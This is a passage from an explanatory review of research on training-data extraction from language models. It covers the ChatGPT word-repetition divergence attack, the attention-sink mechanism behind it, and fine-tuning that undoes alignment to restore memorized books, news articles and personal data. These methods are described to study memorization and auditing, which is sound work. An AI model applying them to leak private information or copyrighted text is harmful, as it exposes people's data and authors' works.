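| Last 50 tokens reproduced exactly | 3.5% | 75% |
| Exact or nearly exact | about 7.5% | 84% |

When given the openings of these strings, the chat model completed fewer than one in ten, even though it had memorized them. The instruct model had also memorized most of them, which suggests that both models got them from shared pretraining data. Nasr and colleagues think the strings survived fine-tuning because pretraining often lasts orders of magnitude longer.

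The experiment cannot show how much text alignment erased, because its sample included only strings that the chat model had output, which excludes any passage that training had erased. It also cannot separate the effect of the chat format from that of the change in the weights, and Nasr and colleagues name alignment and chat templates together as the likely cause. A cleaner comparison would need the base model for gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has not released. Meta does publish its base models, and Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between base and instruction-tuned Llama.

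### Memorized code before and after reinforcement learning

Pappu and colleagues, at Google, could follow the same model through each stage of training. They started with Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on Python programs that a larger Gemini model had written for the experiment. They then ran reinforcement learning with three values of α. Neither the prompts at this stage nor the reward model's training data included the test programs, so any change in memorization was a side effect of the reinforcement learning.

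To leave out lines that any good model could guess, Pappu and colleagues counted an example as memorized only if the model's completion came within a normalized edit distance of 0.1 of the original and a control model, which had never trained on the test programs, did not come close. They also excluded very short targets and those that the model could have copied from the prompt. After fine-tuning, 319 of 3,526 examples met this standard. (The paper also gives the size of the set as 3,562, but the share is 9% either way.)

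A second group of programs contained 100 invented file paths that looked like personal information, each with a person's name and a project folder. Each path appeared in about 15 programs.

| | Before reinforcement learning | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 319 examples still memorized | 100% | 43–47% | 43–47% | 43–47% |
| Completions that reproduced the file path | 54.8% | 54.8% | 46.8% | 12.6% |

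The results for the file paths matched the formula's prediction. Under the strongest penalty (the highest α), the model reproduced them exactly as often as before, and under the weakest, the rate fell by more than three quarters. By contrast, more than half of the 319 examples no longer counted as memorized even under the strongest penalty. Weakening the penalty a hundredfold changed that share little, but the failed completions differed more from the originals. The paper's abstract says that memorized examples remain so "in the majority of cases", although only 43–47% of these examples did.

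These losses are hard to interpret because the test used greedy decoding. If reinforcement learning lowered a memorized line from the most probable completion to the second most probable, the test would count the example as lost. Pappu and colleagues did not try repeated sampling, other prompts or further fine-tuning to see whether the missing lines would return. Their reward model judged code quality, and nothing in the experiment rewarded refusals. The memorized text came from a short round of fine-tuning, whereas a famous book may occur many times in pretraining data. Xiong and colleagues say it is an open question which memorized data will persist through reinforcement learning.

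The study also measured how much text the later stages add. When the researchers fine-tuned a model directly on the test programs, it memorized 17.6% of the examples in the first group. When they used the programs only to train the reward model, the language model memorized 0.9%. A score for a whole response carries very little information about its wording. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preferred and rejected responses. Such methods can make a model memorize much more new text. With one of them, IPO, two of Google's Gemma models memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the same examples.

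### Forgetting after fine-tuning on Java

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a large share of pretraining text much harder to extract. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested this on StarCoder2, a family of code models with public training data. They picked 1,000 Java passages with more than three duplicates in the pretraining data and tested whether the models could complete them. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the test after each epoch (one pass through the files). The table shows the share of passages for which a model, given a 100-token opening, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

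| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 39.5% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.5% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The paper states that around 30% of the previously extractable samples were no longer extractable, but its figures show a larger effect. For the largest model, the extraction rate fell by 30 percentage points, from 45.5% to 15.5%, a reduction of about two thirds. For the smallest model, the reduction was nearly three quarters.

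Fine-tuning reduced the share of license passages in the test that StarCoder2-3B could complete from 68.55% to 6.45%, or from 85 passages to 8. The share for dictionaries and other blocks of stored data fell less, from 75.61% to 18.90%. The fine-tuning files may explain why licenses were affected most. They came from projects with strong copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms, and StarCoder2's developers had excluded such projects from pretraining. The fine-tuned model could reproduce many of the new license passages. It may have learned to continue a familiar opening with a new license instead of the old one, in which case the old text could still be in the weights.

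Salerno and colleagues did not test for recovery. Like Pappu and colleagues, they made one greedy attempt per prompt, and they did not try to bring the lost passages back by sampling or retraining. Parts of their data nevertheless suggest that some of the text was still there:

- The 7-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.5% of the passages after one epoch and 11.6% after three. The researchers had removed test passages that also occurred in the fine-tuning files, so the model was recovering them while it trained on other code. They attribute the early dip to the model's adjustment to new data.
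- Longer openings recovered more. With 250 tokens instead of 100, the fine-tuned 15-billion-parameter model completed 23.5% of the passages, up from 15.5%.
- Many failures were partial. The same model's average BLEU score fell from 0.71 to 0.54, a much smaller drop than the one in exact matches.

None of this accounts for all the missing passages, and the models may no longer have some of them memorized. The fine-tuning also differed from alignment training because it taught the models to complete lines of Java, not to converse or refuse requests. Still, it shows that a fairly small amount of further training can do more than add refusals to an otherwise unchanged model.

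### Asking a tuned model in its own format

Some tests for memorized text give a model the opening of a passage, but instruction tuning teaches the model to treat that kind of prompt differently. Kassem and colleagues used instructions instead, and had another language model, Zephyr 7B, write them. Zephyr proposed 24 versions of a request, and a program scored each by how closely the target model's answer matched the training passage, with a deduction if the prompt contained too much of the passage. The best version went into the next round, and after three rounds the researchers kept the best prompt overall.

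Several models that other groups made by tuning Meta's Llama, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, appeared to reveal less training text than base Llama when prompted with the original openings. With the optimized instructions, the tuned models revealed more than base Llama did under any method tested. For Tulu, the average overlap with the original text rose from 0.27 to 0.36 on GitHub code and from 0.17 to 0.23 on books.

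These scores are far too low for the outputs to count as copies. They use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing other words in between, so two different accounts of the same scene can score well above zero. The comparison also favored the tuned models, which got the best of dozens of prompts, most of them written with access to the full passage, while the base model got the plain opening or a different kind of optimized prompt. In their conclusion, Kassem and colleagues caution that the result does not mean that tuned models regurgitate more data or are more vulnerable.

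They also ran their method on books outside the training data, where any overlap had to come from the prompt or from good guessing. These books scored an average of 16.7 out of 100, against 23.3 for books in the training data, so most of the overlap would have appeared without any memorization. The remaining 6.6 points are better evidence that the instructions drew on training text, though they could also reflect differences between the two sets of books.

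## How repeating one word made chat models emit training data

In July 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT stopped behaving like a chatbot when they asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model behind ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text. They call this shift away from a repetitive task "divergence". Much of the new text was nonsense, but some of it matched older web pages word for word.

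The team didn't recognize the copying at first. According to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behavior on July 11 while working on another paper, but it wasn't until July 31 that a first analysis found long runs of the output in the Pile. In early August, other researchers independently found the same behavior and also didn't realize that the output was training text.

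### What came out

The team spent about $200 in fees to extract thousands of passages of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in their 9-terabyte web corpus. The 2023 preprint reports over 10,000 unique examples. The 2025 paper reports 27,171 for the same budget in its results section, but its introduction still gives "more than 10,000".

The attack made ChatGPT emit training text about 40 to 150 times as often as ordinary prompting did, depending on the baseline. The usual figure of 150 comes from a baseline in which copied sequences made up 0.02% of tokens. That puts the attack's rate at about 3%, roughly three times that of the instruct model that emitted more training text. A smaller run of 1,000 ordinary prompts gave a baseline of 0.08%, which would make the increase closer to 40-fold.

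The longest copied string, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long, and several hundred others exceeded 1,000. Nasr and colleagues also found paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of a *Nature* article, a bitcoin address and a lot of JavaScript. The bitcoin address is especially good evidence of memorization because it is random, so no model could produce it by chance. Some outputs merged two sources, such as two common software licenses.

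The output also contained personal data, including a real person's email signature with contact details. The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for names, birthdays, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, using search patterns and a language model. They then looked up each candidate in the web corpus to exclude details that ChatGPT had invented. By this count, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorized personal information. The 2025 paper has a lower figure, 9.5% of 15,309 outputs, but it counts only phone numbers and email addresses.

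Those percentages are shares of outputs, not of people. Although 16.9% of 15,000 is more than 2,500 outputs, the preprint puts the number of individuals at "dozens". Many of the details presumably belonged to organizations or appeared more than once.

### Estimating what was left

Over 93% of the memorized strings appeared only once in the output the team collected. This suggests that the team had seen only a small part of the memorized text the model could produce, because more strings would probably have repeated if they had seen most of it.

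To estimate how many fish are in a lake, ecologists catch and mark N fish, return them, and later catch K more. If L of these are marked, the lake holds about NK/L fish. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Memorized strings violate this assumption because a model produces some of them far more readily than others, so the formula gives much too low a total.

Nasr and colleagues therefore used a Good–Turing estimator, which doesn't need equal probabilities. Its basic idea is that the chance of seeing something new on the next draw is roughly

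P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of draws so far and N₁ is the number of items that have turned up exactly once. Suppose that a tester has collected 1,000 different strings, of which 930 appeared once, 40 twice and 30 three times. That makes 1,100 draws, so the chance that the next memorized string is new is 930/1,100, or about 85%. To look further ahead, the researchers simulated the next draw from the estimated probabilities, updated the counts and repeated the process many times.

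For ChatGPT, the estimator gave a total of at least 1.5 million unique memorized 50-token sequences. The researchers call this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate" and advise against using it, because the estimator always came out low with too little data when they tested it on GPT-Neo 6B, which they could sample for much longer. After GPT-Neo had generated a billion tokens, the estimate was 3.6 million sequences, but 500 times as much output eventually yielded over 30 million. The estimate stabilized only after about 500 million extracted examples, and the ChatGPT sample was over 1,000 times smaller.

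The researchers preferred a cruder estimate, based on comparing ChatGPT with GPT-Neo. ChatGPT was producing new memorized strings faster than any open model they had tested. If its total followed the same curve as GPT-Neo's, it would reach hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. A gigabyte divided among that many sequences leaves only a few characters for each, so nearly all of them must overlap. The gigabyte figure is also a guess, because it assumes that ChatGPT would behave like GPT-Neo.

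The count was also low because the corpus lacked some of ChatGPT's training data. The automatic search missed about half of what a looser manual search found in the 494 outputs checked. After testing smaller parts of the corpus, the researchers had predicted that doubling its size would add only about 20% more matches. But they assumed that the added text would resemble what was already there, and ChatGPT's training data may well have included sources unlike the four public datasets in the corpus.

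In the same check, the researchers found no match on the web for 344 of the 494 outputs, so the check did not show that these were copied. Someone who had only ChatGPT's text, without a corpus or a search engine, would have had trouble telling a real person's phone number from an invented one.

### Auditing only the aligned model

The attack gave outside researchers their first list of passages that a closed chat model was known to have memorized. They could then check whether a standard test would have found those passages.

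Nasr and colleagues ran a completion test on the 1,000 longest memorized strings. The chat model completed 3.5% of them, and the instruct model completed 75%. An auditor who tested only the chat model would have wrongly recorded 965 of the strings as not memorized. An auditor who tested the instruct model would still have missed about one in six, even if near-verbatim completions counted as memorized.

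These error rates might differ for other text, but the problem is general. A chat model that never learned a passage will fail to complete it, and so will one that learned the passage but treats its opening as a badly phrased question. Because the test gives both models the same score, an aligned model's low score could reflect suppression, and an auditor needs other evidence before concluding that the text was removed.

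Ordinary use of a model is not enough to show how often it can emit training text. When the researchers published their findings, OpenAI was reporting 100 million weekly users, and as far as the researchers could tell, none of them had noticed that ChatGPT could emit training text this often. OpenAI's documents discuss privacy testing for GPT-4, so the company had probably tested gpt-3.5-turbo as well.

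*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* recommends testing base models directly and considers an objection. A base model trained on much of the web can produce hate speech, but nobody concludes that the chatbot built on it is unsafe, because alignment is meant to prevent such output. A company could say the same about memorized text. This argument is reasonable if the concern is what users will see, but much weaker if the concern is what the weights contain, because alignment may not change that. The post recommends testing the base model, the aligned model and the complete product, because each test can reveal a problem that the others miss. Only OpenAI could run all three tests for ChatGPT, since it has not released the base model.

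### How repetition displaces the instruction

Nasr and colleagues tentatively attributed the divergence to how models are pretrained. Developers usually join many documents into one long training example, with a special marker between them. A model learns that the text before a marker is irrelevant to the new document after it. OpenAI prevents users from typing this marker into ChatGPT, but the researchers suspected that repeating one word many times had a similar effect.

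They found some support for this in Llama 7B, an open model from Meta. As a word was repeated, the model's internal vectors for it quickly came to resemble those for the start-of-text token. Ordinary text did not have this effect.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the process in more detail. Its explanation depends on attention. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, and attention updates each list by mixing in information from that token and the ones before it. Weights that add up to 1 determine how much each token contributes.

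In most language models, the first token receives a very large share of the attention weights, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks are useful because they keep the model from mixing information from different tokens too much. A layer that has little to add can put most of its attention on the first token and leave the others nearly unchanged.

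Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 creates its sink in three steps:

1. The first attention layer mostly gives weight to tokens other than the one it is updating. The first token has nothing before it, so all its weight has to fall on itself, and it ends up with a distinctive representation.
2. A very small number of neurons in the next layer respond to this representation and add huge values to it.
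3. In later layers, the huge values attract attention from the rest of the text.

Other work supports parts of this account. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tried each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of them triggered the huge values, so the position matters far more than the token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the huge values do.

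Repetition interferes with the first step. When a token follows hundreds of copies of itself, the layer mixes in nothing new even if it gives all its weight to other tokens. Its output is almost the same as for a first token, so the neurons respond the same way and the repeated words also become sinks.

Yona and colleagues also prove that when a fixed sequence of tokens is followed by n copies of a token x, the model's representation of the last copy converges, as n grows, to its representation of x on its own. In a chat, the fixed tokens would include the user's instruction, so in the limit the representation is the same as if the user had given no instruction.

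The proof for a single layer is short. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token. Every copy of x contributes the same vector, so it makes no difference how the weight is divided among the copies. Only the k fixed tokens can pull the average away from that vector, and none of them can have a weight greater than e^δ/n, where δ is a constant that reflects how strongly the model can favor one token over another. If r is the length of the longest vector, the two averages differ by at most

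2rk e^δ / n

which shrinks toward zero as n increases. The rest of the layer can magnify this difference only by a fixed factor, and so can each later layer, so the difference still vanishes in a deep model.

If the weights were all equal, a 20-token instruction would have 29% of the total weight after 50 copies of the word, but only 2% after 980. Real models can give an instruction much more weight than that, and δ allows for this. The theorem also doesn't give the number of copies needed, which could in principle exceed the longest text a model can handle.

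In practice, 500 copies were enough to show the convergence in the first layer of Llama 2. Creating an attention sink took about 450 copies for Llama 1 7B, 1,000 for Llama 2 7B, 1,200 for a Mistral model and 4,000 for Llama 3 8B.

The theorem fits a finding from the original attack, which worked only with single-token words. When given longer words, ChatGPT either kept repeating them or replied that the task was unproductive. Nasr and colleagues measured the difference in the instruct model, whose probabilities they could see. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. Repeating a two-token word produces an alternating sequence of tokens, which the theorem does not cover.

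To test whether the neurons cause the huge values, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much each added to the representation of the first token, set the output of the top candidates to zero, and ran the model on 1,200 repetitions of a word. In Llama 2, disabling two neurons greatly reduced the values for both the first token and the repeated tokens. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the neurons.

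They then tried a more selective edit, which left the first token's sink alone and held one neuron at an ordinary level for every later token. In their examples from Llama 1, this prevented the divergence. The edit did little harm to performance on five standard benchmarks. Across three models, 13 of the 15 scores changed by less than one point, and the largest loss was 1.83 points.

### From divergence to training text

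This explains why a model stops repeating a word, but not why it then writes out its training data, which Yona and colleagues list as an open question. Their main example of a leak is also weak. After repeating "as", a Pythia model wrote a few sentences about 3D printing, which they describe as a rephrasing of a web page in its training data. The two passages share a subject but little wording, and the model could have written its introduction to the subject without having memorized the page.

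One possibility is that a model that has lost track of its instruction behaves as if it were starting a new document, and that models often start new documents with memorized text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, provide some evidence for the second claim. They gave open base models only the token that marks the start of a document and compared the output with the models' full training data. With OLMo 3 32B, 41.4% of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the training data, compared with about 9% when they gave the same model the openings of real training documents.

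Most of the copied text was boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matching outputs from OLMo 3 and found that 72 were code or coding exercises. But 6.6% of outputs from Comma, a smaller model, contained runs of text that occurred only once in its training data. A model can therefore recite quite a lot without a prompt. However, the researchers tested only base models, and they warn against applying their results to models with further training, such as ChatGPT.

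The original study also contains a counterexample to the reset explanation. Llama 7B, the model whose repeated tokens came to resemble the start of a text, diverged without emitting training data.

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that distinguishes copying from nonsense. At each step, they measured the entropy of the model's prediction:

H = −Σ p log p

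The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. The entropy H is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. In Llama 2 70B, memorized text such as Psalm 23 came after a sustained period of high entropy. Outputs that became nonsense or kept repeating usually had no such period.

This would fit the idea of a reset, because almost anything can come at the start of a document. But Ko and colleagues don't claim that high entropy alone causes copying, and repetition gave them very few copied passages to generalize from.

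### Other models diverged without copying much

Nasr and colleagues tried the repetition attack on 12 open models. All of them diverged, at very different rates, but they almost never went on to produce memorized text. The attack did not work on GPT-4. It had some success with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released after the preprint came out. The researchers spent $113 and recovered text from 23 training documents.

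| Model | How often it diverged | Copied text | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% of 3,750 runs | 0.35% of tokens in divergent runs | Nasr and colleagues |
| Pythia 1.4B | 85.3% of runs | in under 0.05% of cases | Nasr and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% of 500 runs | in 0.2% of runs | Ko and colleagues |

Ko and colleagues also tested three aligned Llama models and got no copied text at all.

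The open models may have memorized less than gpt-3.5-turbo, but that cannot fully explain why they copied less after divergence. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo on the same data many times to get good performance from a model that was cheap to run, and they showed that models trained this way emit a larger share of their training data. But under ordinary random prompting, 0.79% of the tokens from Llama 65B belonged to copied sequences, almost as many as the 0.85% from OpenAI's instruct model. After divergence, Llama 65B copied in fewer than 0.14% of cases.

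The results for Llama 2 70B show more directly that a model can have plenty of memorized text that repetition rarely extracts. When Ko and colleagues prompted it with short Wikipedia snippets, 8.6% of its responses contained a copied passage of 50 tokens. With repetition, the figure was 0.2%. Nobody has shown why gpt-3.5-turbo responded differently to repetition.

### The patch

Nasr and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterward, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as possible violations of its terms of service.

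The fix did not reach every version at once. A reporter tried the prompt on GPT-3.5 through two services for The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. OpenAI's service returned only endless repetitions. Microsoft's cloud service still returned random text after a while, though the reporter could not confirm that any of it was training data. The two services may have run different versions of the model, or the same version with different safeguards.

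By 2025, the researchers reported, this particular attack no longer worked. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* had already argued that stopping it would be easy and would not solve the problem. The post borrows a distinction from computer security between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, and an exploit, which is one way of taking advantage of it. Repeating a word was the exploit, and the vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorized a large amount of text and could diverge. A company can block the exploit without changing what the model has memorized, either by filtering out prompts that repeat a word or by training the model to refuse them.

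Yona and colleagues' neuron edit goes deeper than a prompt filter because it changes how the model processes repetition. They also found inputs that create the same sinks without repeating any word, which a filter for repeated words would miss, but they did not measure whether these inputs release training text. Even a perfect repair of the sink mechanism would prevent only one kind of divergence. "The Raven" and the email signature would remain in the weights, where other methods could still reach them. Nasr and colleagues used one such method, fine-tuning, to get gpt-3.5-turbo to complete many of the same strings with no repeated words in the prompt.

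## How fine-tuning brings suppressed text back

Fine-tuning can test whether alignment training has removed a passage or only hidden it. A tester trains the aligned model a little further on text that does not contain the passage, then tries again to extract it. If the model now produces the passage, the wording cannot have come from the new training text, so it must have already been in the weights.

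This reasoning depends on long passages being hard to guess. Fine-tuning on a thousand other documents can teach a model to continue text instead of answering it, but it cannot teach the model the details of a story those documents don't contain, such as that the captain of the Orrin Sound ferry has been missing since Lent. Even if a model that has never seen the story guessed very well, giving each correct next word a probability of one in four, it would produce a particular run of five words about once in 1,000 attempts and a run of 50 words about once in 10³⁰.

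A passage can also seem to return for other reasons, so the test needs controls:

- The fine-tuning text may contain the passage, so testers have to exclude any overlap.
- The prompt may give away some of the wording.
- Fine-tuning on novels may make a model better at guessing what novelists write. Testers can measure this by running the same test on novels that the model has never seen. They can also fine-tune on an unrelated author, which gives the model less to imitate.
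- Without the base model's score, nobody can tell how much of the original memorized text came back.

A failure to restore a passage proves much less than a success, because the fine-tuning may have been too brief or used the wrong examples. (Researchers run a similar test, called relearning, on models after unlearning.)

### Training ChatGPT to continue text again

Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service to make gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 behave more like base models. Each of their 1,000 training examples had a user message containing the first four to six tokens of a text and a reply containing the whole text. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

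The researchers prepared two versions of the training set, one with random documents from the Pile and the other with memorized strings that ChatGPT had emitted under the repetition attack. They then ran their random-prompting test on each fine-tuned model with 1,000 prompts and measured the share of its output that belonged to copied 50-token sequences. They did the same with Meta's Llama 2, which has both a base and a chat version.

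| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on Pile documents | After training on memorized strings | Related model without chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 2.48% (instruct model) |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% | not tested |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 4.11% (base model) |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.95% | 1.4% (base model) |
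| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.0% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% (base model) |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on memorized strings increased its copying more than 200-fold, and nearly a quarter of its responses then contained a copied passage. Fine-tuning it on ordinary documents increased copying about 50-fold. The copying usually started well into the response, on average at token 71 for GPT-3.5 and token 104 for GPT-4. The median copied passage was about 500 characters long.

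The models were not repeating their fine-tuning examples. Nasr and colleagues searched those examples for every 50-token sequence that the models had produced after training on memorized strings. They found none of GPT-3.5's sequences and 94 of GPT-4's 195,382, all from meaningless lists of two-letter strings.

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 copied almost seven times as much as the instruct model, which is too large an increase to come only from a return to its behavior before chat training. Fine-tuning on strings the model had already memorized probably also taught it to favor that kind of text. The percentages therefore measure how readily a model recites and are weak evidence of how much it has memorized.

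In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the models would reproduce particular passages. They fine-tuned the models on longer openings, then gave them the beginnings of memorized strings that were not in the fine-tuning set. GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of these strings. In the earlier completion test, the instruct model's rate was about the same, while the untuned chat model's was 3.5%. With excerpts from published books, the rate was about 4% for GPT-3.5 and 6% for GPT-4. The book rates are lower bounds on memorization, since some of the books may not have been in OpenAI's training data.

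The researchers also gave GPT-4 the headlines and first 400 characters of *New York Times* articles. After fine-tuning, it could continue many of the articles that the newspaper had cited in its lawsuit against OpenAI. It did less well on random articles from the same period, perhaps because the newspaper had picked articles that OpenAI's models were known to reproduce. They left fine-tuned GPT-3.5 out of this test because a filter seemed to stop its output after a few tokens of any article in the lawsuit. Fine-tuning had undone much of the effect of alignment on GPT-3.5, but it could not change a filter outside the model's weights.

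### The shortfall in Llama 2

After fine-tuning, Llama 2 Chat 70B copied memorized text at only about a third of its base model's rate. Alignment may have erased the rest of the text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to recover it. Nasr and colleagues lean toward the second explanation and suggest that a stronger attack might recover more.

Fine-tuning the 70B model on memorized strings instead of Pile documents raised its rate of memorized output twelvefold, from 0.12% to 1.44%, although both runs began with the same weights. If the choice of examples can make that much difference, a remaining gap of less than threefold is weak evidence of erasure. The strings were also poorly suited to Llama because they were text that ChatGPT had memorized. Strings extracted from Llama itself might have worked better, as GPT-3.5's own strings did for GPT-3.5.

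The fine-tuning method may also have limited how much text was recovered. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify them. They chose it as a stand-in for OpenAI's method, which is not public.

These results don't rule out that alignment training erases some memorized text. The experiment compared copying rates in freely generated text, so it could not track individual passages from the base model to the chat model to the fine-tuned model. Tracking them would require listing passages that the base model can complete and retesting each one after every stage of training.

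### Nine books in Llama 3.1

*Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this by testing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the same nine public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. The researchers divided each book into overlapping pieces, gave each version 500 tokens at a time and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the original.

Each comparison was scored by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. This measure ignores word order, and 30 tokens is shorter than the usual standard for memorized text, so a moderate score doesn't establish copying. A score of 1 after such a long opening is much stronger evidence.

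The base model had a median similarity above 0.4 on five books and below 0.2 on the other four. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the median was 1. The instruction-tuned model scored close to noise on all nine. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on 500 samples from 43 other Gutenberg books. Its scores rose markedly on the five books that the base model had memorized, reaching about 0.9 on *Alice*, but not on the other four.

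The base model had also scored poorly on those four books, so they are no evidence that instruction tuning erased anything. Project Gutenberg added two of them, *A girl and her ways* and *Christina and the boys*, after the model's training cutoff in December 2023. The other two, *Rosin the Beau* and *Science and Medieval Thought*, were available earlier but are obscure, with two Goodreads ratings between them. Ma and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these two were missing from the training data or too rare to be memorized.

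The two late additions serve as a control. If fine-tuning on old books had merely helped the model guess better by teaching it to write like an old book, their scores should have risen too. The control is imperfect because an old book may have been elsewhere on the web before Gutenberg added it. In a larger test of 32 books, with 1,000 fine-tuning samples, *The Communist Manifesto* reached 0.95, but all five late additions again scored low, including one with thousands of Goodreads ratings.

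Ma and colleagues also gave the base model the same fine-tuning, and its scores hardly changed, as one would expect if fine-tuning removes an obstacle that only the instruction-tuned model has. In the instruction-tuned model, changes to a tiny fraction of the weights, mostly in the lower layers, accounted for the recovery. The restored scores were still generally below those of the base model, so this experiment also does not rule out some loss.

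### Novels from plot summaries

Prompting a model with 500 tokens of a book requires the tester to have part of the book already. Liu and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model would reproduce a book from a description of its plot instead. They used 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half as many words, keeping the events in order. They fine-tuned a model to turn such summaries back into the original excerpts. Then they gave it summaries of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data, asked for an excerpt in the author's style, and collected 100 responses to each summary.

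For 30 of the books, the researchers fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, they fine-tuned the models only on books by the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami. If a model fine-tuned on Murakami reproduces *Twilight*, it cannot have learned the wording from the fine-tuning data.

### How bmc@5 counts copied words

The main measure is book memorization coverage (bmc@k), the share of a book's words that fall in a run of k or more consecutive words the model reproduced. Liu and colleagues set k to 5. Their program ignores punctuation, compares every response with the whole book and pools the matches from all responses. It then removes any run of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and drops what is left of a match if fewer than five words remain.

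Suppose that the second sentence of the ferry story, which has 45 words, is the entire book. The prompt contains this summary:

> The mate, who steers by the smell of the kelp sheds, has replaced a captain missing since Lent.

The model writes two responses, shown here with the words that count in bold:

> Everyone knew that **the captain had been missing since Lent, and the mate** did his best.

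> He steered by the smell of the kelp sheds and **had so far put only two passengers ashore in the wrong county**.

The first response contains two five-word matches, "the captain had been missing" and "since Lent, and the mate". They are separate because the original has "on and off" between them. The second response contains an eight-word match starting at "steered" and a twelve-word match starting at "had". Seven words of the shorter match are in the prompt, so the program discards them, and the one word left is too short to count. The remaining matches cover 5 + 5 + 12 = 22 words, and 22/45 gives a bmc@5 of 49%.

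The model has therefore covered half the book without copying more than 12 words in a row. One of the five-word matches is also suspect because the prompt contains "since Lent" and "the mate", so the model only had to put "and" between them. The program removes runs of five words shared with the prompt, but a shorter phrase from the prompt can still form most of a match.

Liu and colleagues also report the longest run in any single response and the number of separate runs of more than 20 words. Another measure, the longest memorized block, can join matches from different responses. For *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o's longest block was 3,761 words, but its longest run in one response was 467 words. To assemble the block from the responses, a reader would have to know the book or have a copy.

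### What the models reproduced

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average bmc@5 of 7.36% and never copied more than 26 words in a row. Across the three fine-tuned models, the average rose to 35.24% for books by the same author as the fine-tuning data and 48.54% for books by other authors. The second group probably scored higher because it contains more bestsellers. Coverage correlated strongly with a book's number of Goodreads ratings (0.70).

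The averages conceal large differences between books, as these results for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami show.

| Book | bmc@5 before | bmc@5 after | Longest run in one response | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.86% | 91.88% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.79% | 79.15% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.82% | 53.76% | 354 words | 106 |
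| *The Client* | 7.71% | 47.16% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.19% | 42.95% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.26% | 25.44% | 15 words | 0 |

GPT-4o clearly memorized long parts of *Coraline*, but a coverage score near the average does not show that a model has memorized a book. *The Client* had a coverage score of 47% with no copied run longer than 20 words. *Between the World and Me* scored only a little higher, but its longest copied run was more than 17 times as long.

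The match lengths confirm that most of the coverage came from short phrases. The table groups the covered words by the length of the longest match containing each one.

| Fine-tuning data | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murakami, tested on other authors | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Same author as the test book | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

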